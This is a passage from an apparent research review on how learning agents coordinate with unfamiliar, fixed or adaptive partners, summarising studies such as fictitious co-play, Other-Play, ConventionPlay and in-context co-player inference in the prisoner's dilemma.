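Most of these agents had coordinated only with clones. *The Dynamics of Social Interaction among Evolved Model Agents* (Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo, 2023) tested whether agents evolved for perceptual crossing could find unfamiliar partners. In earlier experiments, some agents had used one of the decoys, the fixed object or the shadow, as a clue that their partner was near. The researchers therefore evolved each agent in three settings, one with both decoys and two with only one. They also left out the sensory delay, which their earlier work had shown to be unnecessary.

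The researchers carried out 300 runs, 100 each for networks of two, three and four neurons. In 34 runs, the best agent scored above 0.99. They then tested the agents again from 36,000 starting conditions, in longer trials and with a more precise simulation. Only 26 agents still scored above 0.99, so a nearly perfect score during evolution did not always mean that an agent's solution was reliable.

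Merritt and colleagues then paired robust agents from different runs. A score of 1 meant that the two reliably found each other, and 0.5 was about chance. The three-neuron agents averaged 0.779 and the four-neuron agents 0.841, but most pairs either did well or failed. One would expect this split if the agents had evolved a few incompatible conventions, but neither the agents' strategies nor the similarity of their networks reliably predicted which pairs would succeed. One pair's score fell from 1 to 0.673 when the agents swapped sides of the line.

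Merritt and colleagues also gave one three-neuron agent a decoy that moved back and forth at a constant rate over a constant distance. The decoy couldn't sense the agent, yet for many combinations of rate and distance, the agent kept crossing it as if it were a partner. It did not do this when the decoy had roughly the agent's own rhythm. The agent had learned to leave shadows and fixed objects without having to recognise whether a partner was responding. The researchers tested only this agent with the moving decoy, so others may be less likely to mistake it for a partner.

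### Does coordination belong to the interaction?

Froese and Di Paolo argue that steady travel breaks down with a recording because it depends on contacts that both agents regulate, so neither agent can do it alone. They reject the explanation that an agent detects that its partner isn't responding, because evolution had not selected for this ability and they could explain the failure without it. They conclude that the agents' behaviour creates the interaction, which in turn makes that behaviour possible. Di Paolo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to infants, whose distress at a recording might come from the breakdown of the exchange, without any special mechanism for detecting social responses.

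A sceptic could accept these results but argue that they show only that the agents depend on feedback. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature by switching the heating on and off in response to a thermometer. If it received yesterday's readings instead, the room would soon be too hot or too cold. One could explain that failure by describing the thermostat, the heater and the room and how they affect one another, so it wouldn't show that temperature control belongs to an interaction beyond them.

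Shibuya and colleagues' results partly support this reply. When a recording replaced one of their three robots from the start, the team's score fell from 0.95 to 0.56. When the recording instead took over at step 100, after the robots had settled their roles, the team still scored 0.95 with a recorded front or centre robot, but 0.42 with a recorded rear robot. The rear robot had to follow the others, which a recording can't do, while the front and centre robots could do their jobs without responding. So a team can coordinate with a partner that doesn't respond, as long as that partner's role doesn't require it to.

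The decoy experiment also weakens the general claim that stable coordination needs responses from both sides. Merritt and colleagues' agent kept up its usual back-and-forth movement with an object that never responded, as long as the object had a suitable rhythm.

Froese and Di Paolo's agents may also have failed because they lacked practice. They had never met a recording during evolution, and small errors that a live partner would have corrected could build up. The learners in Bhoopchand and colleagues' experiment, which had trained with a scripted expert, could follow recordings of a person. To test whether agents like Froese and Di Paolo's can learn to do without a partner's responses, researchers could evolve them with recordings as their only partners and reward them for staying close.

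These objections don't refute a more modest version of the interaction argument. Shibuya and colleagues' robots had identical networks, and until step 75 even random noise could change their roles, so nobody could have worked out from one robot's network that it would lead. In that sense, the roles come from the interaction, although the networks, bodies, starting positions and noise together determine the result. Di Paolo and colleagues allow for explanations that combine individual abilities with the dynamics of the interaction. Froese and Di Paolo also say their model doesn't show that infants can't detect whether someone is responding.

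### When is a signal worth evolving?

A partner's failure to respond or signal affects a robot only if the robot has come to depend on those responses or signals. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, studied when such dependence evolves. In his simulation, two e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, had 60 seconds to find a circular patch of food in a square arena one metre wide. They could detect the food only when they were on top of it. Each robot could also emit a simple signal, but the other could detect only where it came from and how strong it was. The robots shared the same controller and were scored on the average fraction of the time they spent on the food, with no reward for signalling.

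In one run, Montes-Gonzalez gave the robots a compass that showed the direction and nearness of the food. They stopped signalling altogether by generation 90 and scored 0.928. In three runs without the compass, the robots did about equally well in three different ways. He then tested the best controller from each run with the signal switched off, and with the signal arriving from a random direction:

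| Strategy without a compass | Time signalling on the food | Time signalling off the food | Normal score | Signal off | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal that means food | 96.3% | 1.3% | 0.588 | 0.460 | 0.353 |
| No signal | 0% | 0% | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.566 |
| Beacon | 82.5% | 99.8% | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.203 |

In the first strategy, a robot signals almost only when it has found food, so the other can go straight there. A misleading direction did more harm than silence. The robots in the third run signalled nearly all the time, which let each keep track of where the other was. Their score was very low with the signal off, partly because their networks had rarely encountered silence. The random signal is a fairer test because the robots still received something, and the large drop in their score shows that they were using the signal's direction.

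Montes-Gonzalez concludes that signals evolve when they provide information the receiver can't get otherwise. This agrees with Ndousse and colleagues' report that a scripted expert helped learners only when it used information hidden from them. But Montes-Gonzalez compared only one run with a compass to three without in the same arena. He carried out three more runs without a compass in an arena 1.5 metres wide. One run in each set of three produced no signals, so a single run with a compass might have produced none about one time in three even if the compass had made no difference. The better reason to accept the conclusion is that both robots with the compass reached the food in every test, so a signal had almost nothing to add.

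Strategy mattered more in the larger arena. The run that evolved a signal for food scored 0.551, the run without a signal scored 0.387, and the run with a beacon scored 0.229. Knowing where the other robot is may help little, or even mislead, if that robot is still searching. However, there was only one run of each kind, so some of the difference may come from how well each run happened to evolve.

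Even a useful signal may never evolve, because signalling and listening help only when both are present. A partner with a fixed rule to signal whenever it finds food could solve this problem. *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) describes a similar experiment. Two robots with separate controllers evolved together, but a hand-written rule made each robot signal in at least 90% of its decisions once it had reached the food. Each robot therefore evolved with a partner whose signalling was largely fixed, although the rest of the partner's behaviour kept changing.

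The signals made no reliable difference to whether the robots reached the food. Over 500 test episodes, one robot succeeded 49.8% of the time with the signal and 49.0% without it, and the other succeeded 71.2% of the time with it and 73.4% without it. Both robots could already sense the direction of the food, so the signal gave them little new information. Stuck robots got free more often when they heard a signal, 12.2% of the time compared with 1.5%. But they heard signals only after their partner had reached the food, so they may have got free because the partner was no longer in their way.

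## What changes when the learner meets many partners, or partners that adapt?

A learner that always trains with the same fixed partner can rely on all of that partner's habits. If the partner changes from game to game, then to do well on average the learner must either behave in a way that suits every partner or work out during the game which kind it has met. Some partners also adapt during a game, by a fixed rule. The learner may then be able to influence which convention the two use.

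### Frozen partners of differing skill

Carroll and colleagues had trained their cooking agents with a frozen imitation of people, which required recordings of human games. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a method that needs no recordings, called fictitious co-play:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random seed.
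2. Save three copies of each agent: one before training, one from when it reached half of its final reward, and one from the end.
3. Freeze all 96 copies and train a new learner with partners drawn from them at random.

Partners from different seeds have different conventions, and the three copies have different levels of skill. Because the partners are frozen, the learner has to adjust to them.

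Strouse and colleagues tested the method in five Overcooked kitchens. They also trained some learners without the early copies, and others with partners whose networks differed in size and type. The table gives the average number of soups a pair delivered per game.

| Partners in training | With an imitation of people | With unfamiliar self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
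| Finished agents, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three copies | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| All three copies, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Partners of differing skill made the largest difference. The learner improved with untrained agents, which is unsurprising because the pool contained agents just like them. It also improved with the agent that imitated people, which is better evidence of generalization because nothing in the pool came from human play.

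In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways. Pairs of a person and the fictitious co-play learner delivered more soups on average than pairs with any other agent, and people preferred this learner to the other agents. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

These results also bear on why Carroll and colleagues' human model helped. They doubted that the variety of its behaviour was the reason, since training in a population had brought no such benefit. But agents that learn together in a shared-reward game tend to become alike, so such a population may offer little variety. Strouse and colleagues' frozen partners were varied, and a learner trained with them did better than one trained with an imitation of people. The comparison was somewhat unfair to imitation, though,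 because Strouse and colleagues had only five human games for each kitchen and used half of that data to build the training partner.

### Avoiding arbitrary choices

Agents from separate training runs often clash because each run has settled on different arbitrary conventions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to train agents that avoid such conventions. In their simplest example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The nine have no labels that both players know, so two strangers who each pick one of them will match only one time in nine. They do better by both choosing the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

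Self-play doesn't lead to this choice. Two agents that train together can settle on one of the better levers and earn 1 point every time, but each will usually fail when paired with an agent from another run.

Other-Play changes the training partner. A symmetry of a game is a way of relabelling its situations and actions that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers. In each training game, the learner plays with a copy of itself whose labels have been shuffled by a random symmetry φ. It maximises

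J_OP(π) = E_φ[J(π, φ(π))],

where φ(π) is the relabelled copy and E_φ is the average over all the symmetries. Let p be the probability that the learner picks the tenth lever. After relabelling, the copy's remaining choices fall evenly on the other nine, so

J_OP = 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

This is 0.9 when p is 1 and about 0.11 when p is 0. The curve bends upwards, so its maximum is at one of these two ends. The higher end is p = 1, so the learner should always choose the tenth lever.

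In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, which gives 5! = 120 symmetries. During Other-Play training, the partner may see a yellow hint as blue, so agents can't rely on a convention that yellow means "play your fifth card", but they can still learn conventions that don't depend on the particular colour. Hu and colleagues report that Other-Play agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with independently trained agents and, in preliminary tests, with people.

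Other-Play doesn't teach an agent to adopt a partner's existing convention. If a fixed partner always pulls the third lever, an agent that always pulls the tenth earns nothing, while a learner trained with that partner would earn 1 point each time. Other-Play assumes that the partner has prepared for strangers in the same way. Sriraman and colleagues object that people often follow conventions from their own past, even when a more neutral choice is available. The method also requires knowing the game's symmetries in advance.

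### What belongs to the task and what belongs to the partner

Experience with several partners can help a learner distinguish conventions from the requirements of the task. If every partner does the same thing in some situation, the task probably requires it, but if half do one thing and half do another, the choice is probably a convention.

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, built a network around this idea. It has one task module, which the learner uses with everyone, and a separate partner module for each partner. With partner i, the learner chooses action a in situation s with probability

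π_i(a | s) ∝ g(a | s) · h_i(a | z),

where g comes from the task module, h_i comes from the partner module, and z is a summary of the situation that the task module passes on. Many combinations of g and h_i would produce the same behaviour, so training also penalises the difference

D(s) = Σ_a |g(a | s) − (1/n) Σ_i π_i(a | s)|.

The penalty pushes the task module towards the learner's average behaviour with its n partners.

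In the simplest task, two players each pull one of several arms and score if they pull the same good one. Suppose arm 1 is the only good arm in one situation, while arms 2 and 4 are equally good in another, where half the partners prefer arm 2 and half prefer arm 4. The task module should then put all its probability on arm 1 in the first situation and split it evenly between arms 2 and 4 in the second. When a new partner arrives, the learner keeps the task module and starts a fresh partner module. It can then pull arm 1 in the first situation without further training, and only has to learn whether to pull arm 2 or arm 4 in the second.

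Shih and colleagues first tested whether people carry conventions from one task to the next. They had 23 pairs practise one version of the arm game and then play another. On their first try at the new version, pairs coordinated much better in a situation that kept the same two good arms than in one where the good arms had changed.

They then tested the network in the arm game, a one-colour version of Hanabi, and a block-placing game. In the block-placing game, one player sees a target pattern and moves a red block, while the other moves a blue block without seeing the target. The first player therefore has to move the red block in ways that show where the blue one belongs. In general, learners trained with the penalty adapted to new partners faster than learners with an otherwise similar network trained without it.

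The learner has to know which partner it is playing with, and it needs further training with each new one. The model also assumes that a partner's choice in one situation is independent of its choices in others. This assumption suits the arm game better than driving, where someone who keeps right on one road will almost certainly keep right on the next.

### How a learner comes to represent its partner

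A learner with a memory may adapt to its partner without a separate module or further training. Mon-Williams and colleagues tested whether an ordinary recurrent network trained only for reward would learn to represent its partner's abilities. In their version of Overcooked, the learner decided whether its partner prepared ingredients or served soup, and partners differed in how long they had to wait between actions at each job. The researchers drew the two waiting times independently from six values, giving 36 kinds of training partner. The test partners had a different set of waiting times, some shorter or longer than any in training.

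The learner couldn't see the waiting times, but it would do best by giving each partner the job that partner did faster. Learners trained with varied partners did this more reliably and delivered more soup than a similar network trained with one partner or a network without memory.

To find out what the networks had stored, the researchers recorded their internal activity in games with 46 kinds of partner. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the partner's speed at one of the two jobs from that activity. The probes were useless at the start of a game, when the learner had seen nothing of its partner, and became more accurate as the game went on. They were most accurate for learners that had trained with varied partners and could assign jobs.

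The probes were much less accurate when learners trained with the same varied partners but could not assign jobs, and even less accurate than with learners that had trained with only one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that a network represents its partner's abilities when it can use that information to influence what the partner does.

The probes could partly decode differences between partners even from the activity of single-partner learners, which had no reason to represent them. This suggests that a probe can succeed by detecting the effects of a partner's behavior. A fast partner, for example, delivers soup sooner, and any network that records recent events will carry some trace of this. A successful probe therefore shows that the learner's activity contains information about the partner, but not that the learner uses it.

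Changing the partner during a game gave more direct evidence. The researchers trained a learner with partners that sometimes changed partway through a game. They tested it with a partner that was fast at one job for the first 300 steps and fast at the other for the next 300. Soup production recovered after the change, and the learner switched the partner to the job it now did faster. The learner's internal activity also shifted towards the pattern it showed with partners of the second kind.

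In another experiment, the learners saw only their own position and direction and what they were carrying. Their partners differed in how often they acted at random. Learners trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for learners without memory. So a learner can adapt to a partner it can't see, if the partner's behaviour affects what happens to the learner.

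### Partners that can follow some conventions but not others

Most of the partners discussed so far stick to one way of playing, so the learner has to adapt to it. A partner that can follow several conventions gives the learner a choice. If the learner adopts the first convention it sees, the pair may miss a better one that the partner could also have followed.

The training method in *ConventionPlay* prepares learners for both kinds of partner. Sriraman and colleagues build up the agents in three levels:

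- **Level 0:** agents trained by self-play, each of which sticks to one convention.
- **Level 1:** followers trained with a limited selection of level-0 agents. They can adapt to the conventions in that selection, but not to all the others.
- **Level 2:** the final learner, which trains with agents from both lower levels.

The followers' limits are essential because, with a mixture of partners, the learner has to find out what each one can do. If every partner could follow any convention, the learner could insist on the best one, and if no partner could adapt, it could conform. The followers are still fixed partners, because their networks never change.

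Trying for a better convention costs time. Imagine a game of 20 rounds in which the partner starts with a convention worth v points a round and may be able to switch to one worth w. A learner that conforms at once earns 20v. If it instead holds out for k rounds, the pair earns nothing in those rounds. After that it earns w a round if the partner switches and v if the learner has to give in. Let a be the probability that the partner can switch. Holding out pays if

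(20 − k)[v + a(w − v)] > 20v,

which means

a > kv / [(20 − k)(w − v)].

With k = 4, v = 2 and w = 8, the learner should try if the chance of a switch is above 1/12. If the partner's current convention is worth 6, the chance must be above 3/4.

In the April 2026 version of their work, Sriraman and colleagues used two simple tasks: a repeated game in which players must choose matching actions, and a rendezvous game in which two players must meet at the same landmark. The table gives coordination efficiency, the share of the achievable return, for the versions of these tasks in which some conventions are worth more than others. Each figure averages three random seeds.

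| Training method | Matching, fixed convention | Matching, adaptive partner | Rendezvous, fixed convention | Rendezvous, adaptive partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to level 0 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 92.6% | 78.5% |
| Fictitious co-play | 47.3% | 64.4% | 94.4% | 74.2% |
| Hierarchy with unlimited followers | 41.7% | 59.1% | 94.3% | 81.1% |
| ConventionPlay | 59.7% | 75.2% | 96.1% | 88.8% |

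The plain best response did well with partners that always went to the same landmark, but with adaptive partners it got only 78.5% of what was possible, compared with 88.8% for ConventionPlay. The comparison with unlimited followers suggests that limiting what the followers can do is an important part of the method. When all landmarks were worth the same, every method reached at least 98% with adaptive partners, because there was no better landmark to steer them towards.

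The October 2026 version uses five seeds and adds a third task, in which two agents have to pass an object back and forth and apply the right tools to it. It also sorts the level-0 agents into conventions automatically by grouping those that get similar returns with the same partners. Sriraman and colleagues no longer compare against a plain best response, so the newer results have no direct equivalent of the gap between 78.5% and 88.8%.

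ConventionPlay kept its advantage when partners adapted. With unequal landmarks, it reached 91.3% efficiency, compared with 74.8% for the best alternative. In the tool task, it reached 67.4%, compared with 18.2% for the best alternative. Many of the other learners got stuck in the tool task because each agent kept waiting for the other to commit to a plan.

But the newer results also show a disadvantage with fixed partners that was absent in April. In the matching game with unequal payoffs, ConventionPlay's efficiency with partners that stuck to one convention was 86.0%, compared with 95.3% for fictitious co-play. Sriraman and colleagues describe the loss as modest, between 0 and 5%. That fits their other measure, return as a share of the game's maximum, on which ConventionPlay scored 36.6% and fictitious co-play 37.4%.

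The two measures differ because efficiency gives equal weight to a partner committed to the worst convention and one committed to the best. The learner has the most to gain by holding out against the worst convention. ConventionPlay held out for 3 to 6 of the 20 rounds against partners committed to that convention, while most other learners gave in after 1 to 3. Losing 6 rounds cuts efficiency with such a partner to 70% but lowers the total score only slightly, because the convention is worth so little.

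### Learners that adapt to each other in the prisoner's dilemma

When players' interests conflict, adapting to a partner leaves a learner open to exploitation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this vulnerability can still lead to cooperation.

In one study, the learners were networks that could take account of all earlier rounds of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against a script with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the learner which kind of partner it had. With this mixture, the learners came to cooperate with each other. The result held over ten random seeds and for two training methods.

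One of the methods was standard reinforcement learning. The other trains a network to predict the rest of the game, including its own actions, and then favours actions that lead to good outcomes in simulated continuations. If p(a | x) is the network's probability of taking action a after history x, and Q(x, a) is the average return in those simulations, the learner acts with probability

π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) exp[βQ(x, a)],

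where β sets how strongly it favours better actions. The network then trains on the resulting games, so the improvement becomes part of its ordinary predictions.

Weis and colleagues took the process apart in three experiments.

First, they trained a learner only with the random scripts. It learned to identify each script from its moves and switch to the best response during the game, which it had to do to score well. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, constant defection earns an average of 3 points a round over all such scripts, and constant cooperation earns 1.5. A learner that ignored its partner's moves would therefore always defect and miss the extra points available from scripts that reward cooperation.

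Next, they froze this learner and trained a new one with it as the only partner. The new learner learned to extort the frozen one. It made cooperation the frozen learner's best response and then took the larger share of the gains, much like the extortionate strategies of Press and Dyson. Although the frozen learner's weights never changed, it could still adapt within a game, and the new learner exploited that ability.

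Finally, they let two of these extorters train together. Each pushed the other towards more cooperation, first within games and then, as training continued, in their lasting policies. A learner that faces an extorter can earn more by cooperating, so when both players are extorters and both can learn, each has a similar reason to become more cooperative. Two of Press and Dyson's extortionate scripts, which can't change, end up defecting against each other instead.

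In the full experiment, the random scripts keep the learners adaptable, which leaves them open to extortion, and the other learners provide someone to extort and be extorted by. Weis and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the training in two ways, and both changes ended in mutual defection:

- They told the learner at the start of each game whether its partner was another learner, or gave it the script's five probabilities. It no longer had to work out from the moves how to respond, so a partner had less opportunity to influence it.
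- They trained the learner only with one other learner. It then had no variety of partners to identify.

The first change is more informative because the learners still met the same mixture of partners. The second change also removed some preliminary training on games between scripts, so the missing scripts may not fully explain the defection.

The skill that leads this kind of learner to cooperate with other learners also helps it exploit a script that doesn't retaliate. If the script always cooperates, for example, the best response is to defect. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models might come to cooperate in the same way, since they too adapt to what they have just read. This remains a conjecture, because their experiments used small networks and a game with two moves.

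### Training against the best possible reply

In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) train the learner against a single opponent that approximates the best response to the learner's current policy, instead of against many partners. If the policy can be exploited, this opponent exploits it, and the learner's reward falls during training instead of after it.

Earlier results for the prisoner's dilemma show which policies do well against such an opponent. The table gives each policy's long-run average payoff when its partner plays a best response and puts enough weight on future rounds.

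| Policy | Average against a best response |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 3 |
| Extortion with a factor of 3 | 3.73 |

Against a best responder, tit for tat scores far higher than always cooperating or always defecting, so this kind of training gives a learner a reason to reciprocate. But extortion scores higher still, so a learner judged only by this score would be safe from exploitation but might learn to exploit others. It would also do badly when paired with a copy of itself.

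The two approaches also make different assumptions. Weis and colleagues group *Best Response Shaping* with methods that calculate how a co-player's learning will respond to the learner, and object that these methods rely on rigid assumptions about how the co-player learns. An opponent that always finds the best response is a demanding test, but real learners often fail to find the best response, as Littman and Stone's memoryless learner did against tit for tat. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, the learner has to play with its partners to discover how they respond.

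### Is a pool of partners just a larger fixed partner?

A learner whose partners come from a fixed pool still faces a fixed problem. The problem is harder when the learner doesn't know which partner it has, but it can overfit to the pool just as it could to a single partner. Axelrod's evolved players, for example, met eight opponents, and some still specialised in exploiting one.

In a larger pool, some of these habits no longer raise the learner's average score. Suppose a habit gains g points with one partner and loses c points with each of the others. In a pool of N equally common partners, it raises the average score only if g is greater than (N − 1)c. With 96 partners, a habit that loses 0.1 points with each of the others has to gain more than 9.5 points with the one it suits. Harper and colleagues' large collection of opponents may have discouraged early defection in the same way.

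The calculation assumes that the learner behaves the same way with everyone. A learner with a memory can recognise a partner and use the habit only with that partner, so the habit barely affects its performance with others. If the pool is small enough for it to learn each partner separately, it also has less reason to develop general skills.

Weis and colleagues avoid this by generating new scripts at random, so a learner practically never meets the same one twice. The range of scripts is still limited, because they all look back only one round, which rules out tit for two tats. Scripts close to familiar strategies are also rare. For example, only one in 100,000 (0.1⁵) has all five probabilities within 0.1 of tit for tat's. A learner that copes with tit for tat must therefore have generalised mostly from scripts that resemble it less closely.

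More complicated games allow more conventions, which makes it harder to train a learner with partners that cover them all. Ten independent choices with two options each allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conventions, and twenty allow more than a million. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method might need an unrealistically large pool of partners in such games, and that researchers' own biases can affect which partners they include. A learner needs fewer partners if it can handle each choice separately, which the method of Shih and colleagues encourages.

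The pool's composition matters as well as its size. In an October 2026 experiment, Sriraman and colleagues used a matching game with four equally valuable conventions, some of which self-play produced much more often than others. A learner trained with the resulting agents mostly met the common conventions. When the researchers sorted the agents by convention and gave each convention equal weight, the learner's return with an even mixture of test partners rose by up to 40%.

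Finding out whether a learner has overfitted to its training pool requires testing it with a different kind of partner. Sriraman and colleagues used two sets of adaptive test partners. They trained one set in much the same way as the training partners and wrote the other by hand. The table shows ConventionPlay's lead in efficiency over the best alternative for the versions with unequal payoffs.

| Task | Lead with trained followers | Lead with hand-written followers |
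|---|---|---|
| Matching | 16.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Rendezvous | 16.5 points | 14.8 points |
| Tools | 49.2 points | 39.6 points |

When the test partners were made in a different way from the training partners, ConventionPlay's lead shrank in all three tasks. It almost disappeared in the matching game, but most of it remained in the other two. Part of the lead therefore seems to depend on test partners that resemble those in training.

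Researchers can also include partners that are still learning, so the pool keeps changing and the learner has no fixed target. This doesn't guarantee a better result. Weis and colleagues found that learners trained from scratch with only each other ended up defecting, while learners that played half of their games with fixed scripts came to cooperate.
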